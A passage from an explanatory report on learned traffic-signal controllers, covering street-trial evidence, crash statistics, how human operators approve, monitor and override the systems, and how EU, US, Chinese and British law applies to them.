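| DALI, Richardson | Three congestion thresholds | 3 | Requests greens through the city's controllers | City's SCATS-type system | No |
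| Traffic-R1, unnamed Chinese city | Language model | 10 | Drafts plans for approval, responds to incidents under supervision | Manual control | No |
| Chaoyang, Beijing | Not stated | 62 | Generates and applies timing plans | Earlier timings | No |
| Haidian, Beijing | Not stated | 19 | Adjusts green times | Fixed timings | No |

### Crash counts from learned speed limits

Crash counts exist for a learned controller on an American motorway, although it sets speed limits rather than signals. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Each sets a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds. The learned policy began setting the limits in March 2024, after running on live data for more than two months without affecting traffic.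 It made 34 million decisions in its first six months of control.

The abstract reports a 26% lower crash rate. The crash table compares the year before the variable limits began, in June 2023, with the year after. The totals here are the sums of its two rows:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At times and places with a lowered limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
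| At times and places with the normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The researchers worked out when the system would have lowered the limit during the year before. The total number of crashes did not fall, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The 26% appears to be the 14% decrease added to the 12% increase, which assumes that all crashes would otherwise have risen by 12%. That assumption may be right, but the 14% decrease could itself be due to chance. There were about 190 crashes in a year instead of 221, and random variation alone often produces a difference of 20 between two such counts. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, a change too large to explain easily by chance.

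Even that decrease is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because an older, rule-based program set the limits until March 2024. The learned policy set them for only about 15 weeks of the follow-up year.

The study's comparison of sensors is more useful to anyone planning a signal trial. The policy warned drivers of slow traffic ahead in 98% of cases when measured with the same radar sensors that feed it, but in 89% when measured with a separate, more precise camera system. The rule-based program, running in the background on the same days, reached 74% by the camera measure. The learned policy was still better, but its own sensors did not detect more than four-fifths of its missed warnings.

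### Failures, complaints and ended trials

Torabi and colleagues report a failure in Richardson. When DALI lost contact with a controller, the last simulated detector it had switched on stayed on. The phase linked to that detector then ran to its maximum green in every cycle, while every other phase got only its minimum. They changed the system so that the controller takes over after two minutes without contact.

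The controllers' clocks also disagreed, so the vehicle detection times sent to the next intersection's program were wrong when they arrived. Failed detectors either stayed in one state for a long time or switched at random, and the city's controllers could not handle either fault. In heavy rain, communication slowed drastically and detectors stopped working properly, so DALI had to hand back control. None of these faults involved the learned thresholds, and a simulation with perfect clocks and detectors would not have revealed them.

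These handovers could also bias the result. The published totals cover the hours when DALI was in control, so if it handed back the intersections in the worst weather, those hours presumably did not count against it.

Preparing for the three weeks of measurements took two years. The team built a simulated copy of the city's road network, connected real controllers to it, and presented results to engineers, the city manager and the city council. Afterwards, Richardson began a year-long upgrade of its communications and detectors so it could extend the system.

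There is little record of failures elsewhere. Zou and colleagues say that traffic agencies' restrictions prevented them from collecting drivers' reactions or analysing how often the language model's errors cause instability on a large scale. An opinion article in Beijing News, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), warns that without a plan for manual takeover, faulty equipment, extreme weather or a network failure could cause widespread disruption, but it describes no actual incident.

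The lack of reported complaints offers little reassurance. Nearly all the results come from the people who built, sold or commissioned the systems, and a supplier whose trial went badly has little reason to publish the results. A driver who waits too long at a red light also has no way to know that a learned controller is responsible, and may not report the delay to anyone.

### What a convincing street trial would need

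As in simulation, a fair baseline needs recently retuned signals, like those in Cambridge, and the same sensor data as the learned controller. On the street, it also needs the same forecasts.

For delays and queues, the two methods should alternate in random order, by day if engineers can switch safely overnight. Neighbouring intersections should switch together, because a change at one affects the traffic at the next. Suppose the average evening delay varies by 15% from day to day. The number of days each method needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, is roughly:

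days = 2 × 7.84 × (daily variation / difference)²

The figure 7.84 comes from requiring the 80% chance of detection and limiting false alarms to 5%. Detecting a 10% difference takes about 35 weekdays per method, or 14 weeks in total, while detecting a 5% difference takes about 141 weekdays per method, or more than a year in total.

A trial should include days when the learned controller fails and the fallback plan takes over in the learned controller's results, because a city that buys the system will have such days too. The trial should run through nights, weekends and bad weather, and the published results should include pedestrians' waiting times and the number and causes of handovers.

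A trial should measure its results with different sensors from those that feed the controller. If both rely on a camera that misses the end of a long queue, the controller does not account for the drivers there, and the trial's results leave them out too.

When a trial alternates daily between learned control and the old system, drivers never get used to either, so the trial cannot show how they behave after months of irregular phase orders. Some intersections should therefore stay under learned control for the whole trial and others under the old system, assigned at random. Cities tend to start with the intersections that had the most crashes last year, where crashes tend to fall the next year even if nothing changes, because the high count was partly bad luck. Random assignment helps prevent cities from crediting the learned controller with that drop.

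### Why crash effects take years to detect

The trials so far were much too short to detect a change in crashes. Assume 15 crashes a year at each intersection, as at the Florida intersections in the federal study of conventional adaptive control. Traffic-R1's three weeks cover 15 evenings of 3.5 hours at 10 intersections, or 525 intersection-hours. At the average rate, that gives:

525 × 15 / 8,760 = 0.9 crashes

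Even if the evening peak is three times as dangerous as the average hour, fewer than three crashes would be normal, so the crash rate could double without anyone being able to tell.

In a longer trial with equal groups of learned and conventional intersections, the number of crashes needed in the conventional group is about:

N = 7.84 × (2 − p) / p²

Here p is the true reduction, so 0.13 means 13% fewer crashes. With ten intersections in each group, the conventional group has about 150 crashes a year.

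| True reduction in crashes | Crashes needed in the conventional group | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 148 | 1 year |
| 13% | 868 | 5.8 years |
| 5% | 6,115 | 41 years |

Detecting the 13% change would take 58 intersections in each group, observed for a year. Sixteen would be enough if engineers knew the old crash rate exactly and accepted a 50% chance of missing the effect. These figures are optimistic because real crash counts vary more than chance alone would produce. Changes in serious crashes take even longer to detect. If one crash in ten causes an injury, detecting a 13% change in injury crashes with the same 20 intersections would take 58 years.

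A dangerous controller would be detected sooner, but even a 30% increase would take about 16 months to detect, and people would be getting hurt in the meantime. Trials therefore need video counts of near-collisions from the first day, including those between turning vehicles and pedestrians, and a limit agreed in advance at which the old timings return.

A study with more intersections needs less time to detect a change in crashes. If Chaoyang had randomly split its 62 intersections into two groups of 31 and left one group on conventional control, it could have detected a 13% change in about two years, provided that its intersections have as many crashes as Florida's.

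## What human operators approve, watch and override

The controller and the conflict monitor let through any timing that obeys the rules, so people have to catch timings that are legal but bad. To do this, an operator needs enough time to judge a decision and some way to tell a good one from a bad one. Traffic-R1 has the best-documented procedure for this. Zou and colleagues call direct online control by the model "infeasible in public infrastructure due to regulatory and safety mandates". That judgment probably reflects the rules in their unnamed city, since VivaCity says its system ran unsupervised in Greater Manchester.

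### Approving tomorrow's plan

In the trial city, a forecasting program predicts the next day's traffic, and Traffic-R1 turns the forecast into a draft timing plan. Experts at the traffic management authority review the draft and must approve it before the signals run it. Traffic-R1 makes live changes only during incidents, under an expert's supervision.

Suppose an operator opens tomorrow's draft for Main Street and Oak Street. Software should already have rejected any plan with a short minimum green, crossing time or clearance interval. The operator then has to judge whether the greens suit the traffic, and one ratio helps with that:

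load = vehicles forecast per cycle / vehicles the green can serve per cycle

In the earlier example of a bad plan for Oak Street, eight vehicles per lane arrive in each cycle but only five get through. The load is 8 / 5 = 1.6, and the queue keeps growing whenever the load is above 1. A screen that lists the highest loads first would put this mistake at the top.

The ratio relies on the same forecast as the plan, so it cannot reveal a bad forecast. Thirty days of data may not include a football match or the first day of school. Operators can therefore best use their time checking what the forecast leaves out, such as tomorrow's events and lane closures.

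Zou and colleagues do not report how many drafts the experts changed or rejected. If the experts approved every draft, the drafts may have been good or the review may have been a formality. A city can test its own reviewers by mixing deliberately bad plans into the approval queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching the signals. An approver who catches only 6 of 20 bad plans would provide little protection.

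### What the labour figures count

Zou and colleagues report that daily working hours fell from "2+" under manual control to "0.5+" with Traffic-R1, a reduction of about 75%. If "2+" means two to three hours and "0.5+" means half an hour to an hour, the reduction could be from 50% to 83%. The lower end would fit the abstract's statement that the model halves operators' workload.

The work that disappeared was probably drafting plans and typing them in. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers keep several plans for each intersection, for different times of day and days of the week, and enter the timings by hand. Other work may have moved elsewhere rather than disappeared, since somebody has to maintain the cameras and radar, retrain the forecasting program and fix the model when it fails. Zou and colleagues do not say whether the hours include these tasks, or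 whether they are for one person or a team. They also recorded the hours during the evening peak, so the figure may leave out plan reviews at other times of day.

Spending the whole half hour on approvals would allow three minutes for each of the ten intersections, or 45 seconds for each of its four daily plans. That is enough time to look at a high load that software has flagged, but not to check every green, and it leaves no time for incidents.

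Chat2SPaT saves typing by letting the engineer describe a plan in ordinary words. A language model converts the description into structured data, and conventional scripts calculate the timings and warn the engineer about conflicting movements and walk signals that are too short. The tool produced the right plan for more than 94% of 306 test descriptions, so up to 18 were wrong. But an engineer who designed the plan knows what it should look like, and will probably spot a mistake more easily than someone judging a plan the model designed.

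### How many intersections one person can supervise

An operator cannot approve every decision of a controller that chooses phases live. *BEVLight* (2026) had people control a simulated intersection, seen from above on a web page, by ranking all the available phases every 10 seconds. It kept more than 5,000 of these decisions, about 14 hours of work, from the runs in which a person achieved shorter waits than max-pressure control. People can make good decisions at that pace, but the task took their full attention for one intersection.

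With Traffic-R1's simulated timings, each intersection needs a decision every 20 seconds. Ten intersections need 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds.

An operator can supervise more intersections by responding only to alarms. The number depends on how often alarms occur and how long each takes:

intersections = minutes available per hour / (alarms per intersection per hour × minutes per alarm)

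If an operator has 30 minutes an hour for alarms, and each intersection raises one alarm every two hours that takes three minutes to handle, the operator can supervise 30 / (0.5 × 3) = 20 intersections. In a storm, each intersection might raise two alarms an hour that take five minutes each, and the operator could supervise only three. Bad weather affects all the intersections at once, as it did in Richardson, where heavy rain forced DALI to hand back control. A city should staff for such days or make sure the signals can run safely on conventional control while alarms wait.

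### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, Morar and Baber (2017) gave people a road-monitoring task with automated suggestions that were right either 25% or 81% of the time. People ignored the unreliable suggestions but tended to accept the more reliable ones, even when these were wrong.

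A later road-management experiment, *Ecological interface design the proximity compatibility principle* (2019), found that people adapted their decisions to the automation's reliability even when nobody told them how reliable it was, but reliability didn't affect how long they spent gathering information. People may therefore learn how far to trust a system on average without getting better at spotting its individual errors.

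Traffic-R1 matched the traffic managers' choice in 85% of written incidents, close to the reliability at which people accepted wrong suggestions. Suppose an operator corrects a share c of the wrong answers but also overrules a share f of the right ones, replacing them with wrong ones:

final accuracy = 0.85 × (1 − f) + 0.15 × c

An operator improves on the model only if the share of its wrong answers they correct is more than 5.7 times the share of its right answers they overrule. An operator who overrules 5% of the right answers has to correct about 28% of the wrong ones to break even. If the model were right 98% of the time, the same operator would make the results worse even if they corrected every error. As models improve, checking each answer becomes a less useful safeguard, and operators should concentrate on cases where they have information the model lacks.

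In early research from the Federal Highway Administration, operators in traffic control centres confirmed more incidents with automatic detection than with manual methods. But a report from CEDR, an association of European road authorities, predicts that the human interface will become the most inconsistent part of the system as stopped-vehicle detection improves.

Some of the evidence on vigilance comes from other fields. *Impact of automation*, a study of railway signalling, cites research showing that high levels of automation may reduce people's awareness of the situation and increase their workload when something abnormal happens. A traffic signal operator could face the same problems if, after weeks with little to do, they had to respond to a crash at an intersection whose current timings they did not choose. The study also cites a rule of thumb that automation with a reliability below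 70% is worse than none. Traffic-R1's 85% is above that level, but the experiment by Morar and Baber suggests that operators would still miss errors.

Loss of skill is harder to assess. The Traffic-R1 trial could not have detected it, because operators stayed in practice by returning to manual control every other week. After a year of approving drafts, they might find it much harder to write a plan for an unexpected road closure. A city could have its operators run some signals without the model one day a month, or practise in a simulator like the one in *BEVLight*, where waiting times under their plans can be compared with those under max-pressure control.

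### Useful alarms

Every alarm should be for something the operator can act on. The limits in this table are examples for Main Street and Oak Street, and a city would have to test its own.

| Alarm | Example limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle or pedestrian movement has waited too long | 155 seconds | Conventional control starts, operator looks for the cause |
| A queue reaches the previous intersection | Detector there covered for 60 seconds | Operator checks the camera and changes the plan |
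| Traffic differs from the forecast | More than chance explains, for 30 minutes | Operator switches to actuated control |
| The mask or filter blocks many requests | 5 in 10 minutes | Engineer investigates the same day |
| The signals have switched to the fallback plan | Every time | Operator confirms that it is working |

The 155-second limit is just above the longest red possible with a fixed phase order and a 45-second maximum green, so a longer wait means something has failed.

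The forecast alarm needs a limit that depends on traffic volume. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever a 15-minute count differs from the forecast by more than 25%. If the forecast for Main Street is 300 vehicles, chance alone will almost never set it off. On Oak Street, with a forecast of 15, chance will set it off in more than one period out of three. An operator who gets that many false alarms will soon start to ignore the real ones.

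Software can do much of the routine monitoring, as in Beijing's Chaoyang district. But automatic detection doesn't reduce the operator's work if every detection triggers an alarm.

### Time to reject a bad action

At half past five, a crash blocks the eastbound lanes of Main Street. The operator confirms the report, and in less than two seconds the model recommends a signal phase.

Traffic-R1's average answer is 437 tokens, or roughly 330 English words. At 250 words a minute, an operator would need about 80 seconds to read it, enough time for the model to make four more decisions. The sample answers in Zou and colleagues' paper are shorter, but one of about 80 words would still take 20 seconds to read, as long as one simulated phase with its clearance.

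The operator can't undo a green immediately either. If the model wrongly gives Main Street a green and the operator rejects it after 3 seconds, the 10-second minimum green still has 7 seconds left and the clearance interval takes another 5.2, so Oak Street has to wait 12.2 seconds. If one of Main Street's lanes towards the crash is still open, three or four more vehicles can enter it before the yellow.

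The default when the operator does nothing therefore matters a great deal. One design applies the model's choice unless somebody objects, so a busy operator who doesn't respond has effectively approved it, while the other keeps conventional control until somebody accepts the model's choice. Zou and colleagues write that the model can make "immediate adjustments under expert supervision", which suggests that its changes do not wait for approval.

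Waiting for an operator's approval is safer when responding to a crash, where a minute's delay in changing the timings usually does little harm. It is too slow for an ambulance that is ten seconds away, but emergency pre-emption can handle that without the model. The operator can also approve a strategy, such as "keep eastbound traffic at red for the next ten minutes", instead of single phases. One decision then covers 30 phases, and the operator has time to look at the camera before making it.

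The control panel should also offer choices that the model lacks, such as all-red.

### Do explanations help operators find mistakes?

Written explanations seem useful for supervision because operators can compare them with the camera picture. Lai and colleagues asked four traffic police officers, nine experienced drivers and two AI specialists to assess LLMLight's reasoning in five randomly chosen situations. All fifteen approved of its reasoning and decisions in every situation. This shows that people find the explanations convincing, but not that the explanations help them reject bad decisions. A better test would give operators 40 decisions, ten of them wrong, and show explanations for only half of the 40. If operators accepted more of the wrong decisions when they saw explanations, the explanations would be doing more harm than good.

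One published Traffic-R1 answer shows how an explanation can mislead even when the decision is sensible. With a large group of students waiting to cross from north to south, the model chooses the phase for north–south through traffic but calls it "Northern and Southern pedestrian crossing". The choice may well be right, because pedestrians often cross at the same time as parallel traffic. In Chat2SPaT, by Wang and colleagues, a crossing can take its timing from a "parent" vehicle phase. At the example intersection, the students would cross Main Street while Oak Street has a green.

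But drivers turning right from Oak Street also have a green. An operator who reads "pedestrian crossing" might think all vehicles have stopped, especially in the trial city, where peak-hour plans include a compulsory pedestrian phase. The 15-second green used in simulation is also too short for this crossing, which needs up to 27 seconds. The students are safe only if the controller shows a walk signal and extends the green, and the explanation mentions neither. The operator's screen should take the phase's name and crossings from the controller's settings, not from the model's text.

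Rewarding a model for choosing the right phase also reinforces any errors in the reasoning behind that choice. Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting on Main Street and 7 on Oak Street. The model writes that Oak Street has 2 and chooses Main Street, so training reinforces the miscount along with the correct choice. If Oak Street has 15 vehicles the next day and the model again writes 2, it will choose the wrong street.

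Zhao and colleagues designed ProcessLight to prevent this by checking each step of the reasoning against the traffic counts. A larger model lists the important claims in advance. A step that makes a false claim scores −1, and any other step scores the fraction of the listed claims it includes.

In a test with planted reasoning errors, outcome-only rewards pushed 22% of the steps in the wrong direction, while the step checks got every direction right. The test favored the checks, because the planted errors were reversed claims that contradict the counts, which is exactly what the program checks. On ordinary answers, a language model acting as judge rated the comparison with the counts correct about 97% of the time. If that rate applied to each decision, an intersection with 180 decisions an hour would get about five wrong verdicts an hour. That error rate is acceptable for training or for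 choosing records to review, but too high for an alarm.

The check also can't detect what an explanation leaves out. Every statement about the queues may be true even if the model ignores a pedestrian who has waited two minutes.

An explanation can be accurate without having influenced the choice. Zou and colleagues criticize systems in which a language model describes another controller's decisions, because the description may not match the controller's real logic. A model that writes its reasoning before choosing can have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues measure each reasoning step's influence by removing it and calculating how much the probabilities of the phases change. If removing a sentence about an ambulance doesn't change them, the ambulance was probably not the reason for the green light.

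Explanations can also vary for the same traffic. Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OracleTSC*, call this "reasoning drift" and found that longer reasoning did not fix it. Their method samples eight answers and counts how many choose each phase. If four choose Main Street and four choose Oak Street, the operator should not trust either explanation much. Agreement is weaker evidence that a choice is right, because a model can make the same mistake eight times. The method also rewards agreement during training, which could make the count less useful as a warning. To limit this risk, it gives the reward only when the queue shrinks by more than a set amount.

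Controllers with readable reasoning may move traffic more slowly. At one simulated intersection in Hangzhou, the average travel time was 147 seconds with the best language model tested, compared with 104 seconds with the best small network.

### Other ways to inspect a decision

Engineers can inspect small neural networks even though these networks produce no written explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) displays the weights that link each signal phase to the queues on each approach, and reports that they agree with traffic-engineering principles. A large weight does not prove that a queue caused the choice of phase, but an engineer can test this by changing that queue in the input and running the network again.

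Operators often need to know what will happen next more than why the model chose a phase. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) draws several choices from the policy, simulates the result of each, and repeats this for a few steps to build a tree of possible futures. The operator sees the most likely path beside one that starts with the policy's second choice, and can compare the queues. This can reveal a problem that appears only several decisions later.

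The forecasts are only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator does not include the crash on Main Street, both paths will show vehicles leaving on green. The tree also contains only actions the policy might choose, so the operator cannot use it to see what would happen under any other action, such as all-red.

Another approach replaces the neural network with rules that people can read. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) converts trained networks into short programs, and *SignalClaw* (2026) uses a language model to write and improve control rules. An engineer can read these rules before they run instead of relying on an explanation written afterwards. But readable rules can still control traffic badly. *SignalClaw* was tested on only one simulated network of 16 intersections, with perfect detection of events. Both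 papers call for human oversight on real streets.

### Taking over and handing back

An operator should be able to take over before understanding the whole situation. One button should stop the model's requests and start the conventional fallback plan. The operator can then spend two minutes looking at the cameras while the signals run safely, and change the timings if necessary. A police officer at the intersection needs a similar switch in the cabinet, which the control room should not be able to override.

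The operator should take over when a camera shows something the model's input leaves out, such as a person in the road or police directing traffic. The operator should also take over when they can't confirm an incident report, or when the model keeps giving green to a road where nothing moves. The screen should always show whether the model, the fallback plan or a person is in control. Otherwise, two people may each think the other is watching the intersection.

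Handing back control needs more care because the operator has to remove everything added during the incident. If the report of the crash stays in Traffic-R1's input after the road reopens, the model may keep directing traffic away from Main Street. Each report should expire after perhaps 15 minutes unless someone renews it.

Before handing control back to the model, the operator should check that the lanes are open, the detectors are working and no movement has an unusually long queue. The model can first run for a few minutes without controlling the lights, so the operator can see which phases it would choose. It should then take over at the end of a clearance interval, and the operator should watch the first few cycles. If the model was trained to coordinate several neighbouring intersections, those under manual control should return to it together.

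### Records and reviews

The records should let reviewers reconstruct what the operator knew at the time. They should include the model's version, its input data, the phase it requested, the phase the lamps showed, any alarms, and what the operator did and why. The requested and displayed phases can differ because of the mask, a minimum green or a fault. Reviewers should treat the model's explanation as part of its output, not as proof of why it acted.

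Ten intersections that each make one decision every 20 seconds produce 43,200 records a day. Engineers should read every record of a takeover, a rejected plan or a long wait, along with a random sample of the rest. If 1% of decisions are bad, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If each record takes 20 seconds to review, 300 records take 100 minutes, which is realistic once a week but not every day.

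The reviews should also cover the operators' decisions. If operators reject many good plans, they may need better information. If they never reject a plan, the planted bad plans can show whether they are still checking.

When a review finds a mistake in the readable rules in *SignalClaw*, an engineer can change one rule and test it again. Correcting a neural network usually means retraining it, which can change its behaviour in situations that were not a problem before.

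### Authority to stop the system

The person on duty should be able to stop the model without asking a manager or the supplier. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes three levels of authority:

| Who may stop the model | Reason | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate danger or a faulty system | 4 hours |
| Designated city official | Unfair waits, poor access or poor service | 72 hours |
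| Civic board that includes residents | Serious or persistent harm | 30 days |

The second and third levels matter because an operator who watches for crashes and long queues may not notice that one group of people waits too long every day. Mushkani measures this with a disparity ratio, which compares the harm to one group with the harm to everyone else, each relative to a baseline, and gives 1.2 as an example limit.

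The choice of baseline matters. In the earlier comparison of two plans, drivers turning left from Oak Street waited 40 seconds under Plan A and 90 under Plan B, while drivers on Main Street waited 20 and 18. A simple ratio of waits is 2 for Plan A and 5 for Plan B, so even the reasonable plan exceeds the limit. If Plan A is the city's existing timing and serves as the baseline, the result is more useful:

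(90 / 40) / (18 / 20) = 2.5

Plan A then scores 1, and only Plan B triggers a pause.

In a simulation with artificial data, Mushkani's override cut the median pedestrian wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and added 6.0 seconds to the average vehicle delay. The override switched the signals to a fixed-time plan with a walk signal in every cycle, which probably explains most of the improvement. A city could get a similar benefit by requiring the learned controller to serve pedestrians just as often.

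*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of language-model systems, supports giving these models a more limited role from the start. It finds evidence that they can interpret incidents, suggest strategies and adjust a controller's settings within limits, but not that they control signals better than specialised methods. If a language model is limited to those tasks, the signals keep running as before when it is stopped.

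Pauses also need a rule for how they end. If the duty engineer's four-hour pause ends at night, the signals should stay on conventional control until a named person has read the record and restarted the model. An automatic restart could bring back the same fault when nobody is watching.

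## What the law requires of cities and suppliers

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory for high-risk systems only, including a way to stop the model and leave the signals in a safe state. It is unclear whether every learned signal controller counts as high-risk. American, Chinese and British law regulates the signals much more than the software that times them.

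### When a signal controller counts as high-risk

The AI Act covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs, a definition reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text. A trained policy fits this definition, but max-pressure control probably doesn't, because people wrote the whole rule. If so, a city could give max-pressure control the same power over the signals without taking on any of the Act's duties.

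The high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software used solely to optimise performance qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

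A supplier can truthfully say that its controller exists to shorten queues. The classification then depends on what happens when the controller fails, and the law on this point can be read in two ways.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support the stricter reading. They classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as high-risk. They also classify a control system that gives some road users priority as high-risk, because a malfunction could cause gridlock, delay ambulances or make crashes more likely. A platform that analyses traffic but triggers no changes is not high-risk.

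Other passages in the same guidelines support the looser reading. They exclude software that only optimises and make it relevant whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A supplier could point out that the controller and conflict monitor block conflicting greens whatever the model outputs.

The stricter reading is more convincing for controllers that act on live traffic, because a conflict monitor does not prevent a yellow trap or a red light that delays an ambulance. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) date from May, two months before the new definition. They acknowledge that they will not be binding even in final form and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

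It is also uncertain which cities the rule covers. The Commission considers a system high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has identified as essential under a separate directive. A large city's road authority might qualify while a small town with an identical controller does not. But DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, uses "critical" to describe digital infrastructure and lists road traffic separately. A court could therefore apply the rule to every road authority.

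### Three kinds of controller

| What the model does | Under the draft guidelines | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts timing plans | Probably not high-risk if it changes nothing itself | A bad plan that nobody notices repeats in every cycle |
| Adjusts each green within limits | High-risk if a critical entity uses it | A fixed phase order and maximum greens limit the harm |
| Chooses every phase | High-risk if a critical entity uses it | The controller and monitor still block conflicting greens |

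In the first case, an engineer's approval does not change the system's class. The European Commission counts human involvement only as evidence that one of the Act's exemptions applies, such as the one for preparatory tasks. That exemption is plausible if the engineer checks the draft against the next day's events and often rewrites it. It is less plausible if the engineer has 45 seconds for each plan and approves nearly all of them, because the draft is then effectively the decision.

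Traffic-R1 would probably not qualify for the exemption if a critical entity used it as the trial city did, because it also changed signals during incidents. Under the guidelines, connected functions count as one system. To keep its drafting tool out of the high-risk class, a supplier would have to separate it completely from live control.

A challenge is most likely to succeed in the second case, because a fixed phase order with maximum green times limits how long a light can stay red.

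### Duties of the supplier and the city

The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the city the "deployer". For road traffic, the supplier assesses its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body, according to the European Parliament and Council.

| Duty | Supplier | City |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks and test against limits set in advance | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous |
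| Data | Use training data that suit the place of use | Make sure the inputs it controls are relevant |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Accuracy and robustness | Declare accuracy, and design for faults and attacks | Compare live results with the declared ones |
| Human oversight | Build in the means to monitor and stop the system | Assign trained people with the authority to use them |

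The last entry in the accuracy row is a sensible way for a city to monitor the system, though the Act does not require it.

"Accuracy" is hard to define for a signal controller, because most traffic situations have no single correct phase. A supplier could declare the average travel time under its controller and leave out the waits on Oak Street. The rule on training data is more useful, because it requires a supplier whose model trained only on artificial grids to have evidence that this training suits a city with T-junctions and trams.

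Six months may be too short to keep the logs, since an injured person in England, for example, normally has three years to sue.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". For traffic signals, that should mean returning to conventional control, since switching off the lamps would be dangerous. The supplier must also enable operators to override the model and stay aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual would do little to prevent that bias. The rule that two people must confirm a result applies only to biometric identification, so one engineer may approve a timing plan.

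Suppliers must report serious incidents to the national authority, and a city that discovers one must tell the supplier immediately. The normal deadline is 15 days, or 10 after a death. A "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days, but even severe gridlock may not count because it eventually clears. Critical entities must separately notify their government of major disruptions, generally within 24 hours.

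An incident is reportable even if the AI caused the harm only indirectly. A fatal crash in a yellow trap would therefore qualify even if every lamp worked properly, provided somebody linked the crash to the AI. Near-collisions and five-minute waits are not reportable, so cities have to collect their own data on them.

The Act exempts critical infrastructure systems from some duties. Cities do not have to do the fundamental rights assessment that public authorities must normally complete before using a high-risk system, so the Act does not make them work out which residents wait longest. The right to demand an explanation of certain decisions does not apply either. Suppliers register these systems nationally instead of in the EU-wide database.

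### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council moved the start date of the rules for Annex III systems, including those used in road traffic, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for safety components of regulated products, such as some radio equipment, start on 2 August 2028. A roadside computer does not fall into the 2028 group merely because its radio needs an outside check for interference, so the 2027 date is the relevant one for most signal controllers.

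Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A city that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, on quality management. Suppliers who prepare now have to decide for themselves what counts as a robust signal controller. Suppliers and cities must already take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the class of AI system.

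The Act also limits street trials of high-risk systems before they go on sale. A trial may last up to six months and be extended once for another six. That is long enough to detect a moderate change in delay, but usually not a change in crashes.

### The United States

In the United States, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD) is the national standard for signals on all roads open to the public. The Federal Highway Administration publishes it, and each state adopts it or a version that substantially conforms to it. The current edition dates from December 2023.

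The manual does not mention reinforcement learning, but its rules limit learned controllers. The length of the yellow may not vary from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan, so a model may not lengthen it in heavy traffic. The manual also forbids the yellow trap unless the city warns drivers with a sign, which restricts the phase order a model may choose at intersections with permissive left turns.

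Choosing the next phase within these limits is a matter of engineering judgment, which the manual reserves for professional engineers and people they supervise. Because a model cannot hold a licence, an engineer has to take responsibility for its phase list, its limits and the evidence that it works.

A signal project that uses money from the federal Highway Trust Fund also needs a systems engineering analysis covering requirements, alternative technologies, testing procedures and the resources to run the system. That analysis is a natural place to ask whether retuned actuated control would do as well. The requirement does not apply to projects that a city pays for alone.

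### China and Great Britain

China's Road Traffic Safety Law puts the traffic police in charge of road safety and requires signals to meet national standards. Mandatory standards cover signal controllers (GB 25280) and the installation of traffic lights (GB 14886). A police officer directing traffic overrides the lights, including those set by a learned controller.

The law does not mention AI control, and Beijing's Haidian district already lets software extend green lights in live traffic. The mandates that kept Traffic-R1 from controlling signals directly may therefore be local rules. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that produce content for the public, so they probably do not apply to a language model used only inside a traffic department.

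In Great Britain, national regulations fix the appearance and sequence of the signals, and local authorities have a duty to keep traffic, including pedestrians, moving. No general AI statute requires approval of a learned controller. This helps explain how VivaCity could run its system unsupervised in Greater Manchester in 2020, after reaching an agreement with the local authority.

### Who answers for a harmful timing decision

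Suppose a learned controller keeps the light on Oak Street red for six minutes, and a driver gives up waiting, drives through and injures a cyclist. The driver is the obvious defendant, but the cyclist may also have a claim against the city or the supplier. The cyclist cannot sue the model, because it is not a legal person.

New York's highest court decided a similar question in *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), in which people injured in a collision blamed the clearance interval of a Buffalo traffic signal. The city was not liable because its safety board had studied the intersection and had a reasonable basis for the timing. The court added that a city must keep reviewing its plan in light of experience.

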